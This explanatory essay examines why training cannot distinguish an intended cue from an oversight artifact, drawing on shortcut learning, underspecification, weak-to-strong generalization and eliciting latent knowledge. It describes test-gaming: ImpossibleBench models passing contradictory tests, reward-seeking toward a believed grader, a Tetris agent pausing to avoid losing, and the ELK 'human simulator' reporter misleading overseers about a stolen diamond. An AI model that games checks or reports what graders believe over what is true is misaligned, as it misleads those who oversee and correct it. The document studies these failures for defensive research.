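# When two cues predict reward, which one does a model learn?

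## Why training cannot tell an intended feature from an oversight artifact

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure gives the result a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies train language models to write software this way, usually with rewards based on tests, which are short programs that run the new code and check what it does. SWE-Gym, a public collection of such tasks, is a typical example. Each task pairs a code repository and a bug report with the tests that accompanied the original human fix (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, 2026). The model reads the report but never sees the tests, and it proposes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

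The policy is the model whose outputs earn the reward. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and reward is one of several signals that can guide it. Essays and advice can't be graded with a test suite, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on human or AI judgements and use it to score the policy's outputs. Much of the controlled evidence, however, comes from classifiers, which learn to label inputs, such as a photograph as "cow". Labels guide a classifier's training in the way that reward guides a policy's.

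The trainers of a coding model want correct code, but they reward code that passes the tests. On programming-contest problems, passing the tests can match correctness very closely. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025) passed every correct solution that its makers had collected and failed every incorrect one. Most test suites are looser. Those of *CodeContests-O* (2026) accept 89.37% of correct solutions and reject 90.89% of incorrect ones, while the original CodeContests collection rejects only 81.52% of incorrect ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that extra tests and filtering had already cut the original collection's rate of false positives, wrong programs that count as correct, from 62% to 4%.

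Repairs to real software are a harder case. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym with two families of language models and ran code to confirm each suspected error. Of the distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong, and 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that some correct fix would fail. So it takes a lot of work on the tests before "correct" and "passes these tests" nearly always agree. The well-tested case is still the right place to start, because the difficulty arises even when every reward is right.

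### Two cues and four cells

A cue is any property of an input or output that predicts the label or reward. The intended feature is the cue the trainers want the model to follow. An oversight artifact is a cue that predicts reward only because of how someone checks the work. In a coding task graded by tests, the intended feature is the correctness of the code, and the oversight artifact is that the code passes those particular tests. Each of these two cues can be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

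| | Passes these tests | Fails these tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Both: a sound fix | Intended feature only: a sound fix that lacks some detail the tests happen to require |
| **Incorrect** | Artifact only: a faulty fix whose fault no test covers | Neither: a faulty fix that the tests catch |

Both mixed cells occur in practice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so many valid fixes fail before the tests start. For the opposite cell, Zhang and colleagues describe a patch for the data library pandas that passed every original test but ignored one of the arguments it should have handled.

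Suppose a training run yields 1,000 patches, none of them in a mixed cell. Two simple rules for predicting which patches earn reward would then score as follows.

| Cell | Patches | "Correct code earns reward": right on | "Code that passes earns reward": right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Intended feature only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artifact only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 400 | 400 | 400 |
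| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

When the two cues agree on an example, the intended rule and the artifact rule give the same answer, so the example adds equally to both scores. Only separating examples, those on which the cues disagree, can make the scores differ. If the reward matches the intended feature on *c* of them and the artifact on *a* of them, out of *N* examples in all, the intended rule leads by (*c* − *a*)/*N*. Without separating examples, *c* and *a* are both zero and the rules tie, however many examples the training set contains.

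The same argument applies to policies as well as rules. One policy might write correct code regardless of the tests, while another writes whatever will pass them. On tasks where only correct code passes, both policies earn the same reward, so an algorithm that uses only the reward has no basis for turning one into the other.

In the University of Tübingen textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call such training data diagonal because it fills only the two diagonal cells of a table that crosses the two cues. They argue that no algorithm can identify the intended cue from this data alone. Whichever cue the model adopts, someone could later choose the other as the real task, and the training data would fit that choice equally well. Methods that seem to succeed on purely diagonal data must therefore use outside information, such as a guess about which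 cue is unwanted.

### The conflict test

Finding out which cue a model follows requires a conflict test, which gives the model cases where the cues disagree. In a simple example from *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a study of classifiers built from language models, researchers train a classifier to separate Spanish-language code from English prose, so that language and type of text predict the label equally well. They then give it Spanish prose and English code. If the classifier groups Spanish prose with the Spanish code, it has learned language, and if it groups it with the English prose, it has learned the difference between code and prose.

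Mucsányi and colleagues score such a test by labelling the same cases once by each cue and computing the model's accuracy under both labellings. If all four combinations of the cues are equally common, accuracy should be high for the cue the model learned and near chance for the other. If there are two classes and the test includes only cases where the cues disagree, the two accuracies add up to 100%, because every answer that fits one cue contradicts the other. The result is often mixed. For example, a model may follow one cue on 70% of the cases and the other on 30%.

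*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this disagreement for coding models by altering the tests in existing benchmark tasks so that they contradict the written specification, for example by changing one expected output from 2 to 3. A program that meets the specification then fails, so any pass means that the model followed the tests instead. Several leading models passed some of these tasks, at rates that varied considerably with the wording of the instructions. By default, the models can read the tests, whereas the policies in SWE-Gym cannot, so the benchmark measures what a model does with an artifact it can see.

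When the check is a grader whose preferences the model can only infer, the conflict between grader and developer has to be in the model's beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research fine-tuned two copies of one model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite style, and the second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which the second copy used the style from the rate at which the first did. A positive gap means that the model's style follows what it believes the grader prefers. They compared two copies because a single copy might adopt a style merely from reading about it so often.

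The usual check on a trained model is the held-out test, for which developers set aside a random part of the data before training. This test catches memorisation, because a rule that fits only the training examples will fail on new ones. But a random sample from diagonal data is also diagonal, so both rules in the table above would get full marks on it. Rare separating examples barely change the scores. If they make up 1% of the data, the two rules' scores can differ by at most one percentage point. In the training runs of Zhang and colleagues, held-out scores varied by chance between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points.

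D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In their simplest example, an epidemic, infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the same early curve. But under the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%.

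D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from British genetic records, each using a different choice among closely correlated gene variants. All did about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so the researchers could tell almost nothing from the British scores about which predictors would do well on the other groups.

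Policies pose a further problem because their held-out scores usually come from the same kind of checker as the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with additional tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches that otherwise passed in a sample. The policy's held-out scores did not change detectably, but those scores could not have shown a drop in such patches, because the benchmarks' own tests also let wrong patches through.

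### Shortcut learning

This framing comes mainly from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It argues that many failures researchers had studied separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, are one phenomenon. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. An oversight artifact produces one kind of shortcut.

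In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images with the same layout very well. When the researchers control for location, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

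Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible rules into nested sets, using the example of a model that must tell stars from moons. Most rules don't fit the training data ("say star if any pixel is white"). Some fit the training data but fail on new images from the same source. A smaller set also passes that test, and it includes three quite different rules: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Only tests on systematically different images, such as ones with objects of random size, can rule out some of these. Shape is the intended solution because people expect the model to use it, and that expectation appears nowhere in the data.

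They also note that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken the location shortcut. It would have learned a different rule from the same images and labels. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, the popular version of the argument, Geirhos and two co-authors write that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer location over shape, and later that networks always learn the easiest solution. The convolutional example shows how both claims can hold, because the preference comes from the learner rather than the data. One likely source is simplicity bias, a general pull towards simple cues.

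Most of their cases are image classifiers, including a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. They discuss reinforcement learning briefly, using the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. The Tetris example differs from the stars and moons in an important way.

### Uniform cases and faulty reward

Every label in the stars-and-moons data is right, but the cases are too uniform to separate shape from location. In Tetris, the reward itself is wrong in some cases, because a paused game escapes the penalty for losing even though it is not good play. Both problems can leave a model following the wrong cue, and people often confuse them. We can see the difference in the counts if we replace ten of the 1,000 patches above with incorrect ones that pass the tests.

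| Ten of the 1,000 patches | Intended rule is right on | Artifact rule is right on |
|---|---|---|
| No mixed patches occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong but passing; a careful reviewer gives them 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Wrong but passing; the tests alone give them 1 | 990 | 1,000 |

When the training cases are too uniform to separate the rules, the intended rule earns as much reward as any other, and new cases that separate them, rewarded correctly, would make it earn the most. When the reward is faulty, another rule already earns more than the intended one, and more cases from the same checker won't change that. The remedy is a better checker. Even with a perfect checker, Højmark and colleagues point out, a policy that pursues the grader's approval could still go astray in situations where nobody is grading.

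SWE-Gym shows how a faulty reward affects training. In one task, the bug report calls for a warning without giving its text, but a hidden test passes only if the warning matches the developers' exact sentence. The model made eight attempts, and all of them added a warning. Two matched the sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so the update favoured the two passing attempts over four that failed only on wording. Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which 30 of 40 attempts did what the report requested and earned nothing, while the only attempt to earn reward went beyond the request. Such faults may be common in hard tasks. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 benchmark problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description, though problems that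 a model fails are more likely than others to be broken.

D'Amour and colleagues make a closely related distinction between underspecified failures and structural failures. In a structural failure, a model with the intended behaviour cannot reach the best score on the training distribution. This can happen even when the labels are correct. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink could carry information available nowhere else in the image.

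Comparing copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point can help distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. A structural conflict should give every copy the same defect, whereas underspecification should let the copies behave differently. Disagreement between copies is therefore good evidence of underspecification. Agreement is weaker evidence of a structural conflict, because a strong enough bias towards one cue would make every copy learn that cue even when the training data fit both.

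Experiments on goal misgeneralization mostly study policies trained on cases where the two cues agree, and experiments on reward hacking mostly study faulty reward. In practice, one training set can contain both problems. Most of its examples don't separate the cues, and a few reward the wrong one. Which cue a model then learns may depend on how reliably each one predicts the reward, how easily the network learns each one, and which it learns first. The amount of data, the share of examples that separate the cues, and a language model's tendencies from earlier training may also matter. Reinforcement learning, reward models, and the instructions a model sees during training could each change the outcome.

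## How reliably each cue predicts the reward

A cue's predictivity is the share of training examples on which it agrees with the label or reward, and its noise is the share on which it disagrees. If two cues are both 100% predictive, the data give no reason to prefer either, but if one is noisier, the data favour the other, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the intended feature agrees with the reward on 90% of examples and the artifact on 99%. If an ideal learner knows both figures and aims only to predict the reward, how should it combine the two cues?

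### How an ideal learner weighs two cues

Nitzan and Paroush solved the same problem in 1982 for someone combining the advice of several experts. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) set out the assumptions behind the solution in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Applied to cues, the solution assumes that high and low rewards are equally common and that each cue is as reliable for one as for the other. It also assumes that the cues are independent given the reward, so an error in one cue doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

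Before the learner observes any cue, the odds of a high reward are 1 to 1. A cue with predictivity *p* points to a high reward with probability *p* if the reward is high, and with probability 1 − *p* if it is low. By Bayes' rule, a cue that points to a high reward multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and one that points to a low reward divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each cue gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which the learner adds if the cue points to a high reward and subtracts if it points to a low one. The learner predicts a high reward if the total is positive.

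The intended feature is right 90% of the time, which gives it odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, the natural logarithm of those odds. The artifact is right 99% of the time, which gives it odds of 99 to 1 and a weight of 4.60. When the two cues conflict, the odds in favour of the artifact are 99/9, or 11 to 1, so its prediction is right with probability 11/12. The expected counts in 1,000 examples give the same answer.

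| | Artifact right | Artifact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended feature right** | 891 | 9 |
| **Intended feature wrong** | 99 | 1 |

The cues conflict on 108 examples, and the artifact is right on 99 of them.

With only two cues, the one with more weight always determines the prediction. The intended feature changes only the learner's confidence, which is 99.9% when the cues agree and 92% when they conflict. More cues could change the prediction. Two independent cues that are each 90% reliable have a combined weight of 4.39, slightly too little to outweigh the artifact, while three have 6.59, which is enough.

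Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption. It is doubtful here, since both cues may well fail on the same hard cases. But dependence has a limited effect with two cues, because the artifact rule is right on 9% more of the examples than the intended feature, however their errors overlap. If the two cues never fail together, they conflict on 11% of examples, and the artifact is right on 10 in every 11 of those. If the artifact fails only where the intended feature also fails, they conflict on 9% of examples, and the artifact is right on all of them.

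The weight also grows without limit as predictivity approaches 100%, so a cue that never fails has infinite weight and overrides any number of cues that sometimes fail. A learner that estimates predictivity from a small sample can give a cue infinite weight by mistake, because a cue that is right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of making no errors in 50 examples.

### Random and systematic grader errors

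If the trainers mean to reward the intended feature, it fails to predict the reward only when the grader makes a mistake. If the grader gives the wrong reward in 10% of cases, the intended feature's predictivity is 90%, whatever kind of mistakes these are. But whether another cue can predict the reward better depends on the kind of mistakes.

Suppose a tired grader presses the wrong button on a random 10% of outputs. No cue can predict these errors, so no cue can predict the reward on new examples with more than 90% accuracy, and the intended cue already achieves that. Now suppose instead that a code reviewer never considers what a program does with empty input, and so gives a high reward to every patch whose only fault is there. If those patches make up 10% of the total, the intended cue is still 90% accurate, but the cue "looks good to this grader" predicts the reward perfectly.

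| Wrong rewards in 1,000 cases | "Correct work earns reward": right on | "Work that looks good to this grader earns reward": right on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 900 | 900 |
| 50 random, 50 systematic | 900 | 950 |
| 100 systematic | 900 | 1,000 |

The artifact rule's lead equals the number of systematic errors, so two equally accurate graders can push a model towards different cues. Test suites make mostly systematic errors, since the same patch normally gets the same result each time. People's judgements contain both systematic and random errors, which is one difficulty in training reward models on them.

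Whether an error is predictable also depends on what the learner can see. In the SWE-Gym task whose hidden test required one exact sentence, a policy with access to the test could have predicted the reward every time. But a policy that couldn't see the test had no way to work out the wording from the bug report, so its reward among reasonable fixes was close to random.

Trainers can correct for an evaluator's systematic errors if they understand the cause. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) use an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had succeeded. If the trainers know what an evaluator believed, they can credit the approval to grasping rather than to the position of the hand. Lang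 and Forré prove that feedback interpreted this way can fully determine what the evaluator values if the evaluator's beliefs cover a wide enough range of situations. This result is theoretical, and applying it requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, which trainers rarely have.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem is most serious when the grader is wrong about what happened and cannot tell. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the actions if the forecast looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The trainers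 therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and two different reporters would do well on those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms and gives the true answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Once the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

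If the human answers contain systematic errors, the simulator reproduces them and fits the training data better, as in the bottom row of the table above. Christiano and colleagues note that even a few errors could be decisive. They suggest an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 if 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, and about one in a billion if it takes a billion examples. They think trainers could get close to this by, for example, penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, having an AI critic point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the result.

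If the answers were flawless, however, the two reporters would tie, and the outcome would depend on which one the training method tends to find. One argument for the translator is that it should be simpler, so a penalty on complexity should favour it. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and draw conclusions, whereas the translator only needs a way to find each human concept in the predictor's state.

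The reply is that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as rigid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, translation takes more and more work, and at some point simulating a person becomes simpler. But the size of the human model may not be fixed either, because people who label examples with help from AI assistants may reach conclusions that are hard to simulate.

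Christiano and colleagues consider several other ways to favour the translator over the simulator. A penalty on computing time might do so, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But if the training questions require little inference, simulating a person may also take little computing time. Another option is to penalise the reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor represents the theft, while the simulator needs the finished video. This fails if the thief disables the camera first, since it is then clear what people will believe before it is clear whether the theft will happen. They are more hopeful about checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many cases, but a bad reporter might learn to pass those checks as well.

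The Alignment Research Center then held a contest and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each. One family would penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. If a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, the translator gives much the same answer throughout, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe" when the screen becomes too fast for the camera to catch. The counterexample is a predictor that stores facts as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's state only slightly, but it greatly changes the world that state describes.

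The contest set a very high standard, because one plausible counterexample was enough to rule out a method. Such a counterexample shows that a model could learn the simulator, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether the difficulty was fundamental, and none of these arguments is based on an experiment.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

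In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this question. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model, called the weak supervisor, stands in for a fallible human. The large model, called the strong student, could learn either to answer correctly or to predict the supervisor's answers.

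They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling accuracy. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that ceiling that the student closes. In a version with image classifiers, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 41.5%.

Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, which are several generations old. The researchers trained classifiers, reward models, and models that chose chess moves, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

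On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. Reward models did worst, usually recovering about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that, in all three settings, agreement was often noticeably higher than that. On a task with two possible answers, this means that both models were wrong more often than only the student was. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

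The student copied the supervisor more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The researchers had more success when they added a term to the training objective that favoured confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the students copied far fewer mistakes.

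An appendix compares random and systematic errors using linear classifiers that read a language model's activations. In one experiment, a student learned from a supervisor's labels. The supervisor used some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every error. The student did little better than its supervisor. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Trained on these, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of one imperfect supervisor. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the calculation for an ideal learner predicts.

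When the researchers made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each prompt, average recovery on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, it was only 4.6%. They warn that their main results may therefore be too optimistic, because language models have had little need to learn how smaller models make mistakes, but future models will probably represent human judgement very well.

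In later theoretical work, *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) explain why the kind of error matters. They analyse linear students trained to minimise squared error. In their main case, the student's error comes from the part of the true answer it cannot represent and the part of the supervisor's error it can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error does not affect the student. In one example, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. Li and Cai also prove that trainers cannot always determine which case they are in from unlabelled data, however much they have, so they need some correct labels.

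Training longer on weak labels does not reliably make up for their errors. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on biased labels does not in general converge on the right answer in its regression setting. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied a small image network. With plenty of data, the student corrected errors in its labels early on, but further training could undo the gain. Burns and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training for too long on a weak model's labels.

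A supervisor may itself have learned a shortcut. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider a supervisor trained mostly on typical cases, such as cows in pastures, with a small share of exceptions, such as cows in deserts. The student learns from the supervisor's labels on new data, which may contain a different share of exceptions. In their linear model, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor if the two shares match. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and the benefit tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on several image benchmarks supported the theory. The problem was still open in mid-2026, when *Trust Functions* (2026) described a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and proposed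 learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

### Label noise and the complexity of the rule

Random errors in the reward make every cue less predictive but leave their order unchanged. If each reward in the opening example has a 10% chance of flipping, the intended feature matches the reward 82% of the time instead of 90%, and the artifact 89.2% instead of 99%. When the two cues conflict, the artifact matches the reward 5/6 of the time, down from 11/12. Noise can also affect how complex a rule the model learns, which matters if one cue is simpler than the other. The results of two classifier studies seem to conflict on whether noise makes the learned rule simpler or more complex.

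*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise leads to simpler rules. Suppose a rule is wrong on 5% of cases. If 10% of the labels flip at random, it is wrong on 14%, and the variance of its errors rises from about 0.05 to 0.12, so training accuracy becomes a less reliable guide to accuracy on new data. Analysts who check their models on held-out data notice the gap between training and held-out accuracy and switch to a simpler type of model. In simulations with decision trees on four real datasets, the best tree depth decreased as noise increased.

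Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, found that training on noisy labels first can lead neural networks to use more complex features. They trained a network on data with 10% of the labels flipped, then continued on the correct labels. To see which features it used, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test examples. On artificial data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, a network trained without the noisy labels depended entirely on the simplest feature, and shuffling that feature cut accuracy to 50.3%. After training on noisy labels first, the same shuffling cut accuracy only to 64.2%, and shuffling the more complex features also lowered accuracy somewhat.

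Two differences between the set-ups could explain the disagreement. Semenova and colleagues leave the noise in the data, and an analyst responds by restricting the set of possible models. Vashisht and colleagues keep the same large network and remove the noise halfway through training. They suggest that the network learns a complicated rule to fit the flipped labels, then keeps a similar rule when the correct labels return. A noisy reward normally stays noisy, as in the first study, but developers don't usually respond by switching to a smaller model, so neither result applies directly to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

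The effect in the second study was also modest. The networks were trained on photographs of birds whose backgrounds always matched their type. Starting training with noisy labels raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 38.5% to 44.1%. That is still below chance, so the networks classified by the background more often than by the bird.

Another of their experiments shows how strongly a cue's predictivity can affect what a network learns. Each image combined a handwritten digit, which is easy to classify, with a harder picture of clothing. When both matched the label every time, small networks relied on the digit. Their accuracy fell to 52.5% when the researchers shuffled the digits but stayed at 98.3% when they shuffled the clothing. When the digit matched the label only 95% of the time, the networks relied on the clothing instead, with accuracy of 93.1% for shuffled digits and 56.5%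 for shuffled clothing. However, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that some networks kept relying on the less predictive of two cues because it was easier to extract.

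## How easily a network picks up each cue

An ideal learner would follow the more predictive of two cues. A network also has to extract each cue from its input, and some cues are much harder to extract than others. An answer's length, for example, is easy to measure, while checking its correctness may require following a long argument. Hermann and colleagues introduced the term "availability" for how easily a model can extract and use a cue, because predictivity alone could not explain which cues networks relied on.

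The claim that networks rely on the more available cue is only useful if researchers can measure availability without looking at which cue a network ends up using. Otherwise the claim is true by definition. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can give conflicting results. The experiments that established the claim used classifiers, not reward models or policies.

### Measures of availability

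*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that cue. For example, if the examples are placed along a line by their value of the cue, a single cut is enough when every positive example lies to the right of zero and every negative one to the left, but if the classes alternate, the classifier needs a cut at every change. Paren (2026) notes in *Sometimes less is more* that this measure is hard to apply outside toy datasets, since it isn't clear how to count the pieces for a cue like "contains a bird". Counting the linear regions inside a trained network is also difficult, because the counts depend on the architecture and are hard to estimate for large models, according to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*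 (2026).

Frequency describes how quickly a pattern varies. A gradual change in brightness across an image has a low frequency, and fine stripes have a high one. Networks that predict a continuous quantity tend to learn low frequencies first, but Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* that classifiers can learn high frequencies first. They made four artificial image datasets, each with one class whose images contained frequencies from a single band. The network learned to recognise that class first in all four datasets, even when its band was the highest. The order depended on how distinctive the frequencies were, which is partly a matter of predictivity, so low frequency alone is not a reliable sign of availability in a classifier.

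Before training a network, researchers can also test which cues it makes easy to decode. They pass inputs through the network while its weights are still random, then fit a linear classifier to predict the cue from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the cue is decodable before training. Unlike a count of pieces, this measure depends on the network as well as the cue, which is an advantage because the same cue can be available to one architecture and not to another, as with the location of the stars and moons.

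Description length is the number of bits it takes to state a rule. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Each rule assigned a 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. The researchers approximated a rule's description length by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. Even before training, the network computed rules with short descriptions far more often than rules with long ones. When the researchers weakened this tendency by drawing larger random weights, trained networks generalised worse on simple rules.

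The parity rules that Paren uses show how far these measures can diverge. The input is a string of bits, half of which matter. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits that matter are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if only the first and third bits of a four-bit string matter, the label is 1 when exactly one of those two bits is 1.

| | Third bit is 0 | Third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First bit is 0** | Label 0 | Label 1 |
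| **First bit is 1** | Label 1 | Label 0 |

The string 1001 therefore has label 1, and 1011 has label 0. The learner has to work out from examples which of the six possible pairs of bits determines the label. Each bit on its own predicts the label correctly half the time, and so does the parity of any wrong pair, even one that includes a correct bit. A learner that has found part of the answer thus does no better than one that has found none of it. The number of possible sets of bits also grows quickly, from six in a four-bit string to 70 in an eight-bit string and 12,870 in a 16-bit string.

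Parity is simple by description length. The rule takes one sentence to state, and specifying one set out of 12,870 takes fewer than 14 bits. Another measure, sensitivity, counts the single-bit changes that would flip the answer. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) points out that the parity of a whole string has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any bit flips it. In *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that a very short rule can still depend on many inputs jointly, in a way that can't be broken down into smaller parts.

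In Paren's experiments, parity was hard to learn despite its short description. A small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained for 10,000 steps on a constant supply of new examples. It could learn 10-bit parities but not 12-bit ones, although specifying which bits matter takes only about two more bits in the 12-bit case.

Paren expects the various measures of simplicity to agree closely except on specially constructed rules, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the field as using "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". A claim that networks favour simple cues therefore needs to specify the measure of simplicity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) also uses description length as the basis of a theory of how the choice of cue changes with the amount of data.

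### One simple cue and many complex ones

Shah and colleagues studied what a network does when one simple cue and many complex ones are present, and each predicts the label perfectly on its own. Each example was a list of numbers, usually 50. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other. Each of the remaining numbers followed a five-slab pattern, in which the two classes alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts to separate them. The researchers then rotated the data so that no cue corresponded to a single input.

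They randomised some of the cues in the test examples to find out which ones a trained network used. Accuracy should fall to 50% if the network relies entirely on the randomised cues, and stay the same if it ignores them. Vashisht and colleagues later used a similar method, shuffling the cues.

Randomising the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex cues at once didn't change their classifications and left the underlying scores essentially the same. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network with 2,000 hidden units given 249 complex cues and only one simple one.

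The networks could learn the complex cues. When the researchers removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the slabs. Similarly, when images placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

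In these experiments every cue was perfect, so a network lost no accuracy on ordinary test data by using only the simplest. Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue uninformative on a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and paired it with seven-slab cues that were always right. An ideal learner would switch to the slabs, but the fully connected networks kept relying on the simple cue. They scored about 95% on test data, and randomising that cue cut their accuracy to 50%. Trying many training settings did not help. On the training data, however, the networks scored between 98% and 100%, more than the simple cue allows, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning to use the slabs.

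This seems to conflict with Vashisht and colleagues' result with digits and clothing, where networks switched to the clothing once the digit was right only 95% of the time. The results probably differ because the digits and clothing were closer in availability. Telling two kinds of clothing apart is probably much easier for a network than finding seven alternating bands in rotated data. But the two studies have no common scale of availability, so this is hard to check.

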